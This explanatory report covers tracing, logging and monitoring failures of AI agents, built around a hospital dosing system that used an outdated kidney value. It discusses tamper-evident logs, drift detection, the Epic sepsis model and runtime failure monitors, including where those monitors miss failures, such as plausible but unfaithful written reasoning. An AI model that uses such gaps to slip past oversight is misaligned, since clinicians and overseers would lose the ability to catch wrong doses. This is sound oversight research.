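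The altered first entry no longer matches its stored code, 7c1e. Replacing that code with 19d3 breaks the match at the second entry, and replacing the second entry's code breaks the match at the third. Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate all three codes and leave no inconsistency. The hospital therefore has to deposit the latest code, e2a5, with an outsider, such as an auditor, before anyone has a reason to tamper. Removing the third entry leaves a shorter chain that looks valid by itself, but the deposited code would also reveal that removal.

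The chain can't show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the feed labels Monday's value as Thursday's, the chain preserves the wrong label. It also can't reveal an event that the system never logged.

Permanent records may conflict with a duty to delete patient data. A common solution is to keep the patient's details outside the chain and put only their hash inside, so that the hospital can delete the details without breaking the chain. The hash should also cover a random secret, because kidney values have a small range and an outsider could otherwise try every value until one produced the stored hash.

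### Why a complete trace may not reproduce the run

If the hospital reruns Thursday's prescription on Friday, the feed may return a current kidney value, and the agents would then calculate a safe dose. To reproduce the failure, the hospital would have to replace the live call with the result the feed returned on Thursday, which it can do only if it recorded that result.

The model can change as well. A request for "gpt-4" may go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613", so OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model used. The supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time of the investigation. The same model can also give different answers to the same input. Some suppliers accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in generating text, but OpenTelemetry says only that requests with the same seed are "more likely" to return the same result.

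Small differences between runs build up over later steps, so a trace of the original run is better evidence of what happened than any rerun. Replay is still useful for testing causes.

### How much fuller traces improve attribution

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much worse failure attribution gets when parts of the trace are missing. The study used three systems: Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task; Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team; and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. The tasks came from public benchmarks. To collect the traces without altering the agents, the researchers routed every request to the language model through software that copied the request and the response.

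Of 380 runs, 220 failed. Three people with experience of building such systems read the complete traces and marked the responsible component and the step at which failure became inevitable. Their first independent judgements had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

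OpenAI's GPT-4o then had to find the same component and step. In the set-up that did best on recorded traces alone, it could open the inputs and outputs of individual steps and knew the task's correct answer or test result. The researchers removed the inputs, the metadata, or both. The inputs are everything a component received before acting. The metadata include the task instruction, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design.

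| Trace available to GPT-4o | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Without metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Without inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Without either | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 76% is the relative gain in step accuracy, which rises from 0.17 to 0.30, or 13 percentage points. Agent accuracy rises by 12 percentage points, a relative gain of 22%.

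Losing the inputs accounts for most of the fall in step accuracy. A trace of outputs shows the order in which components acted, but not what information each had when it acted. In the hospital, the dosing agent outputs the same wrong dose whether it overlooked the date or never received it. Chen and colleagues also re-examined the 184 failures in the earlier collection by Zhang and colleagues, which contains only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them.

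A gap of 13 points is unlikely to be chance with 220 failures, even though some are repeated runs of the same task. The two-point gap between the last two rows could easily be chance. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the experiment doesn't show how much a newer model would gain. It also doesn't show the value of recording permissions or human approvals, because none of the missing-record tests covered them. Without the correct answer, step accuracy on complete traces was 0.26. Even in the best of these conditions, GPT-4o was wrong about the step in seven out of ten failures.

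More text can also make a model less accurate. GPT-4o's step accuracy was 0.17 when it received the complete trace one step at a time, compared with 0.28 when it received everything at once. Chen and colleagues suspect that the accumulated inputs became too long for the model to use well.

### Identifying the author without a log

If the log is lost, a watermark in the text may help show which agent wrote it. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer adds while the model generates text. In a design that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key marks part of the vocabulary as favoured at each position, and the model chooses favoured words more often than it otherwise would. The developer of a multi-agent system could give each agent a different key.

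If the key favours half the vocabulary, about 50 words in a 100-word unmarked text would be favoured. Only about one such text in 25,000 would have 70 or more by chance, so a count that high would be good evidence of authorship. In a ten-word text, seven or more words would be favoured by chance 17% of the time, so a short drug order contains too little text for this test. Rewording can also erase the pattern, and a hospital that rents its model from a supplier usually can't control word choice in this way. Even a clear result would show only who wrote the dose, not whether a bad input caused it.

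### Event recorders in vehicles

Vehicle rules require a much smaller record. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed without continuous input from the driver. It requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. Entries include the date and time, and some also record the reason, such as a system failure. The recorder must hold at least 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. A separate event data recorder, under UN Regulation No. 160, stores measurements such as speed and braking for the five seconds before a crash.

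Together, these recorders can help establish whether the driver or the system was in control and how the car moved. They don't have to store the camera footage or the software's interpretation of it, so investigators may not be able to tell from them why the car failed to brake.

The hospital could copy the idea with a short, protected list of who handled each order and when. The list would be inexpensive and easy to read, but Thursday's would end with the pharmacist's approval and omit what was on the pharmacist's screen. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) similarly argues that ordinary AI logs of system events, such as inputs, tool calls and errors, aren't enough where people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or ineffective oversight.

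### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the Act's three purposes for these logs, which are to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. Article 12 prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so a log could serve these purposes and still lack the prompt version or the date of a blood sample.

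Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An injured patient may need more than six months to bring a claim, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months could lose the evidence before anyone asks for it.

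These duties do not yet apply. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it postponed most of the obligations in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contains all three articles, beyond the original date of 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The National Law Review includes medical devices among those products, so the later date would apply if the dosing system counts as a high-risk medical device.

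### Storage, privacy and divided records

Many agents send their whole history to the model at every step, so the storage needed to keep every input can grow faster than the length of the run. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the inputs for 30 steps total 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 465,000 tokens, of which only 30,000 are new. Storing each message once and pointing to it from later inputs avoids this repetition.

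The hospital could afford to store even the wasteful version. At roughly four bytes per token, 200 orders a day for six months would take up about 68 gigabytes. Cost is a more serious objection at larger volumes. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank that uses agents to check new clients, and argues that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would become impractical. It recommends more detailed logs for high-stakes work and less detailed ones for tasks such as summarising meetings. It also cites network security, where companies may log only one data packet in a thousand.

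Sampling works well for detecting general trends but poorly for attributing failures. A hospital that kept one trace in a thousand would almost certainly have discarded Thursday's. Keeping only the runs that ended with an error would also have missed it, because Thursday's run ended without one. For drug orders, the sensible way to save storage is to remove duplicate data while keeping every run.

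Privacy is harder to reconcile with full records. Chen and colleagues could publish complete traces because their tasks involved no real users, and they still filtered out possible personal identifiers. The dosing agent's inputs contain patient data that the hospital must protect. For production systems that handle such data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the trace. An engineer could then see the sequence of operations, but only an authorised investigator could open the patient's kidney values. This limits who can read the data but leaves open how long the hospital may keep them.

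Some of the records may never reach the hospital, because the laboratory may run the feed, a software company the dosing agent, and another company the language model. A shared trace identifier can connect their records, but each organisation must still agree to disclose its own. Srikumar and Nguyen want a common format covering which model ran, which tools it used and which data it accessed, with privacy protections built in from the start. This would make the records easier to combine, but it wouldn't oblige the laboratory to hand them over. The hospital can prove from its own trace that the feed returned Monday's value on Thursday, but the reason may exist only in the laboratory's logs. The hospital would therefore need a contractual right to see those logs, agreed before the first failure.

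## Detecting a decline in performance across many cases

A system can get worse without any single case looking unusual. Suppose the hospital's agents write 200 drug orders a day, and the share with a wrong dose rises from 2% to 5%. The average goes from four wrong orders a day to ten, but the daily count varies, and seven would not be very surprising at either rate. Individual wrong orders don't reveal the change, because wrong orders occurred before it too. The 3/n rule doesn't help either, because it assumes a constant failure rate. The hospital has to treat its cases as a stream and decide when the evidence of a change is strong enough to act on.

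### What can change

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of change in clinical data. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input stays the same. If a hospital opens a kidney ward, more of its patients will have weak kidneys, but the correct dose for any given patient doesn't change. In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, as when flu becomes more common in winter. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. If a new guideline halves the dose for patients over 80, an agent that follows the old guideline will start making mistakes even though nobody has altered the agent.

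The system can also change while the patients and the guidelines stay the same, for example when a supplier replaces the model behind the dosing agent without announcing it.

A count of alerts can show that something has changed, but not whether the model has got worse. COVID-19 greatly changed the inputs to models used in American hospitals. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Between the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell 35%. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported too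 many of them. The researchers didn't measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct.

A change can also leave the inputs looking normal. If the hospital's laboratory feed starts delivering three-day-old kidney values for more patients, the values as a group look much as they did before, because the mix of patients changes little in three days. But the relation between the value the agent receives and the dose the patient needs has changed. Comparing the distribution of kidney values from week to week would not reveal this, but tracking the age of the values would.

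The hospital can rerun a fixed set of old cases every night to find out whether the system itself has changed. Pan and colleagues list errors on such sentinel cases among the signals of drift. Because the inputs stay the same, a lasting difference in the agents' answers must come from the system. Answers also vary at random between runs, so the hospital would need to run each case several times before and after a suspected update. Someone also has to revise the correct doses when a guideline changes, or the hospital will keep scoring outdated answers as correct.

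### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence for a change one case at a time. The hospital first chooses two failure rates to compare, here the old rate of 2% and a worse rate of 5% that it wants to detect. Each case then gets a score, the logarithm of how much more likely its result is at 5% than at 2%:

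- a failure scores ln(0.05/0.02), or about +0.92;
- a success scores ln(0.95/0.98), or about −0.03.

The test adds each score to a running sum and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + score of case n)

It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, here 4.6. One failure lifts the sum from zero to 0.92, and about 30 successes in a row bring it back to zero. Starting from zero, six failures within 34 cases are enough for an alarm. More failures are needed if they are further apart.

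While the true rate is 2%, the sum loses about 0.012 per case on average and stays near zero most of the time. After the rate has risen to 5%, the sum gains on average

0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.031 ≈ 0.0163

per case. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) identifies this reversal, from a downward to an upward drift, as the property that makes the method work. The average gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates, a measure of how much evidence one case supplies on average. Dividing the threshold by it gives a first-order estimate of the delay, 4.6/0.0163, or about 280 cases. The estimate is rough because it ignores both the resets to zero, which shorten the delay, and the amount by which the last failure overshoots the threshold, which lengthens it.

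The hospital writes 280 orders in about a day and a half. On average, 14 of them would have the wrong dose instead of the usual five or six, so about eight more patients would get a wrong dose before the alarm.

Without resets, a long good record would delay the alarm. After 10,000 cases at the old rate, the sum would be about −120. If the rate then rose to 5%, the sum would take about 7,500 more cases just to return to zero.

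A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay:

| Threshold | Approximate delay after a rise to 5% | Approximate cases between false alarms | Time between false alarms at 200 orders a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 140 cases | 800 | 4 days |
| 4.6 | 280 cases | 10,000 | 7 weeks |
| 6.9 | 420 cases | 100,000 | 16 months |

Each increase of 2.3 in the threshold adds about 140 cases to the delay but makes false alarms at least ten times rarer. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the general rule that the delay grows in proportion to the threshold b, while the interval between false alarms grows like eᵇ. However, eᵇ is only a lower bound on that interval. For a threshold of 4.6, it is about 100 cases, while the actual interval is 10,000, because a single order provides so little evidence about the failure rate.

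A better test could not shorten the delay by much. According to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a test that allows one false alarm in γ cases needs about ln γ units of evidence before it raises an alarm, and each case adds, on average, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of results after and before the change. CUSUM approaches this limit as γ grows. To detect a change sooner, the hospital would have to accept more false alarms or get more information from each case, for instance by recording how far a dose was from the correct one, not just whether it was wrong.

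The test's speed also depends on the size of the rise the hospital tuned it to detect. If the failure rate goes from 2% to 10%, the average delay falls to about 70 cases. But the sum drifts upward only when the rate is above about 3.3%. If the rate rises only to 3%, the sum still drifts downward, and an alarm comes only after a chance cluster of failures. To detect smaller rises, the hospital has to tune the test to them and accept a longer wait.

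An average over all patients can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose the failure rate rises from 2% to 12% for one patient in ten and stays at 2% for the rest. The overall rate is then 3%, and the test takes a long time to detect such a small increase. A separate CUSUM for the affected group would raise an alarm after about 56 of its patients, or 560 patients overall. But the hospital would have to know in advance which groups to watch, and running several tests on the same patients produces more false alarms than running one.

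### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

A hospital might prefer to repeat an ordinary significance test at the 5% level as new cases arrive. The test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the hospital applies it only once, to a number of cases fixed in advance. Each repetition increases the overall chance of a false alarm.

*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) reports a simulation of repeated testing with 10,000 series of 200 fair coin tosses. A standard test applied after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses wrongly judged the coin unfair at least once in 16.5% of the series. Five tests on separate data would have done so in about 23%, a higher rate because they would not have reused earlier tosses. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that the chance of a false alarm approaches 100% if there is no limit on the number of tests. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that repeated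 testing may be hard to detect from the data alone. Anyone checking a reported decline therefore needs to know how often the hospital tested for one.

Tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results avoid the problem. The one in the coin simulation kept a running ratio of how well two hypotheses explained the tosses, and rejected fairness only if the ratio reached 20. With a fair coin, the chance of the ratio ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, and it did so in 3.1% of the series. Such a test suits a question that the hospital asks once, such as whether a new model version is worse than the old one. CUSUM suits monitoring without an end date, because it limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one.

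### Late and missing outcomes

The calculated delay assumes that the hospital learns at once whether each dose was right. In medicine this information often arrives late, and sometimes not at all. If it takes 30 days to establish that a dose was wrong, the agents write another 6,000 orders before the first relevant result comes in.

Suppose instead that a pharmacist redoes the calculation for 20 randomly chosen orders a day. The test then needs about 280 checked orders, which takes 14 days. In that time the agents write 2,800 orders and get 140 of them wrong, compared with 56 at the old error rate.

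Counting only the harm that staff report misses patients who recover from a wrong dose without anyone noticing, though it would take less work. The count may also rise because staff have become more attentive. Pan and colleagues suggest tracking how often people override the system, which the hospital would know immediately. But a fall in overrides could mean either that the doses have improved or that the pharmacists have stopped checking them carefully. Checking a random sample of orders avoids this ambiguity, provided the checks stay equally strict.

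### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a clinical model that performed worse in use than its supplier reported is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital software. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a risk score every 15 minutes, and the study compared these scores with whether the patient developed sepsis, which happened in 2,552 stays (7%).

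The researchers measured discrimination as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equal to guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model issued alerts for 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all sepsis cases.

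Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. He said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. A score that rises just as a doctor orders antibiotics looks accurate under Epic's definition, although it rises too late to help.

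A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital system measured this effect of timing. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model's AUC was 0.87 over the whole stay, 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was partly relying on signs in the record that clinicians already thought the patient might have sepsis.

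Epic released a new version in 2022 and changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic had started work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, so the study can't have been the original reason for it.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. For each system, the researchers chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The threshold scores ranged from 14 to 37 across the systems, so a hospital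 that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many more cases, or send many more alerts, than it expected. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

The 2021 study measured the model's performance over only one period, so it doesn't show that the model declined. To detect a decline, a hospital first needs its own baseline, with a definition of the outcome that doesn't depend on when its doctors acted.

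### When treatment changes the outcome

A successful warning can make the model that gave it look wrong. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and treatment prevents it, the record shows a warning with no deterioration, just as it would after a false alarm.

Suppose a model gives alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 10 of the other 900. Then 40% of the alerts would be correct, and the model would catch 40 of the 50 patients who deteriorate, or 80%. Now suppose doctors act on the alerts and prevent 20 of the 40 from deteriorating. In the hospital's records, only 20% of the alerts look correct, and the model seems to catch 20 of 30 patients, or 67%. Its predictions haven't changed, but a CUSUM on these records would raise an alarm because treatment prevented some of the deterioration it predicted.

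*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and adding them back. In the example, adding back the 20 prevented cases restores the model's true figures of 40% and 80%. In the paper's simulations, the uncorrected share of correct alerts was off by about 65% of its true value when alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, while the corrected share stayed close to the true value.

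The correction needs an accurate estimate of how well the treatment works. That estimate assumes that the hospital has recorded every factor that influences both who gets treated and how they fare, which nobody can confirm from the data. If doctors give the treatment mainly to patients who look sickest to them, and don't record that impression, the treatment will seem less effective than it is. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, so it wouldn't apply directly to a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

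Withholding the alerts for a random group of patients would give a cleaner comparison. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put those patients at risk once the alerts have become part of normal care.

The bias can also make a system look more accurate than it is. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, so a doubtful alert can end up recorded as correct. The researchers found no change in the recorded sepsis rate after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Their definition also leaves out every patient whose sepsis nobody treated.

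### Estimating performance without outcomes

When outcomes are missing, a hospital can try to estimate performance from the inputs and the model's answers alone. Every method for this replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption.

One method is to reweight old cases. Suppose past checks showed wrong doses for 1% of patients with normal kidneys and 11% of those with weak kidneys. When 10% of the patients had weak kidneys, the overall rate was 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. After the new ward opens, 40% have weak kidneys, and the estimate becomes 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 11% = 5%. The hospital gets this figure without checking any new orders, but it must assume that the rate within each group has stayed the same. A new dosing guideline would break that assumption. The method also can't estimate the rate for a kind of patient that was absent from the old cases.

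Another way to estimate the error rate is to average the model's stated confidence. If the model is still well calibrated and is 98% confident on average, it should be wrong in about 2% of cases. But if a laboratory feed starts delivering old values to a dosing agent, the agent may remain just as confident as before, and the estimate would then stay at 2% while the true error rate rises.

A third approach compares several models. Models that gave the same answers on familiar cases often disagree on unfamiliar ones, so more disagreement can be a sign of trouble. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement in a method called D3M, which is designed to raise an alarm only for shifts that damage performance. They report good results on standard benchmarks and on a large set of hospital data. Disagreement can't reveal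 an error that all the models make. If every model learned from records that predate the new guideline, they may all agree on the outdated dose.

Refining the method can't remove this dependence on assumptions. When a guideline changes, the correct doses can change while the patients and the agents' answers stay the same, and a method that uses only data on the patients and the answers can't detect this. These estimates are still useful for deciding which orders a pharmacist should check first. The hospital should also keep checking a random sample of orders, because checking only the suspicious ones would not give it the overall failure rate.

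### Monitoring clinical AI in use

Few suppliers seem to plan for any of this. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a plan for surveillance after deployment in only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. They describe existing monitoring as mostly manual and sporadic, and propose replacing it with a sequence of formal tests. These check whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen by more than a set amount, and then which patients are affected. Separating the first two checks is useful because a large hospital will detect many harmless changes in its data. But the second check requires data on outcomes, which are scarce, and the paper leaves that problem open. It also covers only predictive models, deliberately excluding language models because monitoring is still unsolved even for the simpler kind.

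*SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample surveillance plan with quarterly reviews and a new validation if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10%. Such a plan gives the hospital a baseline and a rule for acting on it, which would have been useful with the first Epic model. But a quarter is a long time between reviews of drug orders. The agents write about 18,000 orders a quarter, so if the failure rate rose from 2% to 5% just after a review, about 540 more patients would get a wrong dose before the next one.

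## Detecting a failure while a task is running

Tracking failure rates over many orders shows the hospital that its system is getting worse, but only after some patients have had the wrong dose. To protect the patient on Thursday, a monitor has to judge a single order after the feed delivers Monday's kidney value and before a nurse gives the drug.

A monitor that runs during a task has only the trace so far. After each step, or before each action, it turns that partial trace into a verdict or a risk score. If the score crosses a threshold, the monitor warns someone, pauses the run, undoes the last action or stops the run. Its recall is the share of failing runs in which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it raises one. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both.

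### Four kinds of monitor

| Monitor | Input | Rule | Output | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A proposed action and its data | A condition written in advance, such as "the kidney value is less than 24 hours old" | Allow or block | An error for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Data entering the agent | Distance from the data the system learned from | Familiar or unfamiliar | An outdated value that looks ordinary |
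| Trained predictor | The partial trace, including repeated actions, tool errors or stated confidence | A pattern learned from past runs with known outcomes | A probability of failure | A failure that leaves a smooth trace |
| Second language model | The trace and instructions on what to look for | The model's judgement | A verdict, usually with reasons | A plausible mistake it might have made itself |

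A rule on the age of kidney values would have blocked Thursday's order with almost no effort, but someone has to think of the rule first. Rules can also find violations that a check of the final result misses. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five rules on tool use against 359 recorded runs of simulated customer service for a shop. The benchmark counted 265 of the runs as successful, but 21 of those had broken a rule. The paper checked finished runs, but software could apply many such rules before each action.

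Trained predictors detect signs that often precede failure. Failed coding runs, for example, tend to be longer and repeat the same actions. Thursday's run had none of these signs, because no tool returned an error and no agent repeated a step.

A language model can flag a problem that nobody anticipated, but it may flag too many. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave successful runs to language-model judges in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, and the newest ones flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 runs. Some of these may have been real mistakes that the agent later corrected, but a monitor that stopped the run for each of them would be useless. Huang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with no training on the task, to predict failure within the next three steps. It did no better than a simple statistical check on counts of actions, and it needed a model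 call at every step.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the two-layer framework

An agent may handle an unfamiliar input well, so *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes monitoring in two layers. In the first, a separate detector for each data source flags inputs that differ from what the system learned. For images, one method is to hide part of the picture, have a model fill it in, and measure how much the result differs from the original. A large difference suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

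An alert activates the second layer, which shows a human operator how the agent is responding, for example through the agent's written reasoning or a reading of the model's internal activity. The operator then lets the agent continue, interrupts it or switches to a cautious fallback.

In one example, an agent monitors for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. A detector flags an unfamiliar pressure reading. The agent's reasoning shows that it has recognised a possible early sign of a leak and has already taken a cautious control action, so the operator lets it continue.

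Flehmig and colleagues call the framework a conceptual blueprint, and nobody had tested it when the chapter appeared in November 2025. They identify weaknesses in both layers. Many detectors react more strongly to harmless changes in the inputs than to changes that affect the right answer, which produces false alarms. A model's written reasoning may sound plausible without reflecting how it reached its answer, so an operator could approve a bad action because the explanation is convincing. Because a person has to study each alert, the framework suits only decisions that can wait.

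It would probably not have caught the overdose, because Monday's kidney value looked ordinary. Flehmig and colleagues also assume that the infrastructure is reliable, which excludes failures in the connections between programs.

### How early a monitor can predict failure

Several recent systems try to predict that a run will fail before it ends. FailFast, a monitor for coding agents from Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It receives the task description and the last eight steps of the run, together with the latest step that changed the code. Runs can last up to 100 steps, and FailFast raises no alarm in the first 20. Its designers trained it on repeated attempts at real software repairs and tested it on 100 other repairs. For an agent running on the model Qwen3.6-27B, which fails a third of these tasks,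 the results depended on the permitted false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm limit | Failing runs caught | Caught by counting steps alone | Alarms that were real | Tokens saved by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | 19.8% | 76.1% | 20.4% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 29.9% | 69.7% | 28.0% |
| 25% | 68.3% | 50.9% | 58.8% | 49.0% |

Huang and colleagues' monitor, PrefixGuard, caught 56% to 93% of failing runs across four benchmarks at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. In one failed run of 20 steps, it first raised an alert at step 13. Older methods also caught many failures on three of the benchmarks, but mostly just before the run ended, too late to prevent much.

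These results may overstate how much such monitors detect about the run itself. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempts two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores what happens during each run and gives every attempt at the harder task the same high risk score has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within each task, its AUC is 0.50, the same as guessing, because it cannot distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

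Across tens of thousands of recorded runs, a predictor given only each agent's failure rate on each task had an AUC of 0.945 over all runs and 0.50 within tasks. Predictors that used the run itself reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks during the early steps. They improved later in the run, but mainly for weaker agents. For agents based on three Llama-3 models, the AUC within tasks rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. For an agent based on the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at about 0.50.

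FailFast's designers partly guarded against this problem by training it on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. But at a false-alarm limit of 15%, FailFast caught 58% of failing runs with the recent steps in its input and 45% without them, while the step counter caught 41%. A good part of its performance therefore seems to come from task difficulty and run length.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's internal activity gives an earlier warning. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, report that simple classifiers trained on this activity can predict failure from the first round of interaction. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained similar classifiers on two open models and found an average AUC of about 0.51 (chance is 0.5) when comparing runs of the same task. They suspect that such early predictions reflect task difficulty. Their experiment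 used different models and tasks, so it doesn't refute the earlier result. Settling the question would require testing the earlier classifiers on runs of the same task.

An agent's stated confidence becomes informative only late in a task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on five open models for a confidence score at every step of difficult research questions. At the last step, the average AUC was 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tested exceeded 0.60, and even at 90% of the way none reached 0.70. One likely reason is that early confidence often concerned a line of search that the agent later dropped. On one benchmark, agents dropped a line of search at least once in 87% of runs.

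A hospital that knows which cases are difficult could send those patients straight to a pharmacist. To catch an ordinary case that goes wrong, it would do better to check just before the order leaves the system, when the trace is almost complete.

### How many alarms are real

Most of these experiments used agents that fail often. A hospital would presumably not use a system that fails a third of the time, and when failures are rare, most alarms are false.

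Suppose 1% of runs fail, and a monitor catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 10,000 runs:

- 100 fail, and the monitor flags 90 of them;
- 9,900 succeed, and the monitor flags 495 of them.

That makes 585 alarms, of which 90, or about 15%, are real. In general, if p is the failure rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The same monitor gives very different results at other failure rates:

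| Runs that fail | Alarms per 10,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 3,333 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,350 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 585 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 509 | 2% |

As the agents improve, the number of alarms levels off at about 500, because successful runs still set off false alarms. When the failure rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, reviewers have almost as much work but find a tenth as many failures.

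With 200 orders a day and a 1% failure rate, the hospital would get about 12 alarms a day, about two of them real. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes for each alarm, reviewing them would take about two hours. A hospital chain with 20,000 orders a day would get 1,170 alarms and need 195 hours of review, or about 24 pharmacists working eight-hour days. The monitor would still miss 20 wrong orders a day.

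Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more here than raising recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% increases the share of alarms that are real only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.9% increases that share to about half.

The calculation also depends on whether the false-alarm rate is per step or per run. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step and the steps are independent, it will flag 79% of successful 30-step runs. PrefixGuard avoids this by setting a threshold that only about 10% of successful past runs cross at any step. The rate in new runs can still differ.

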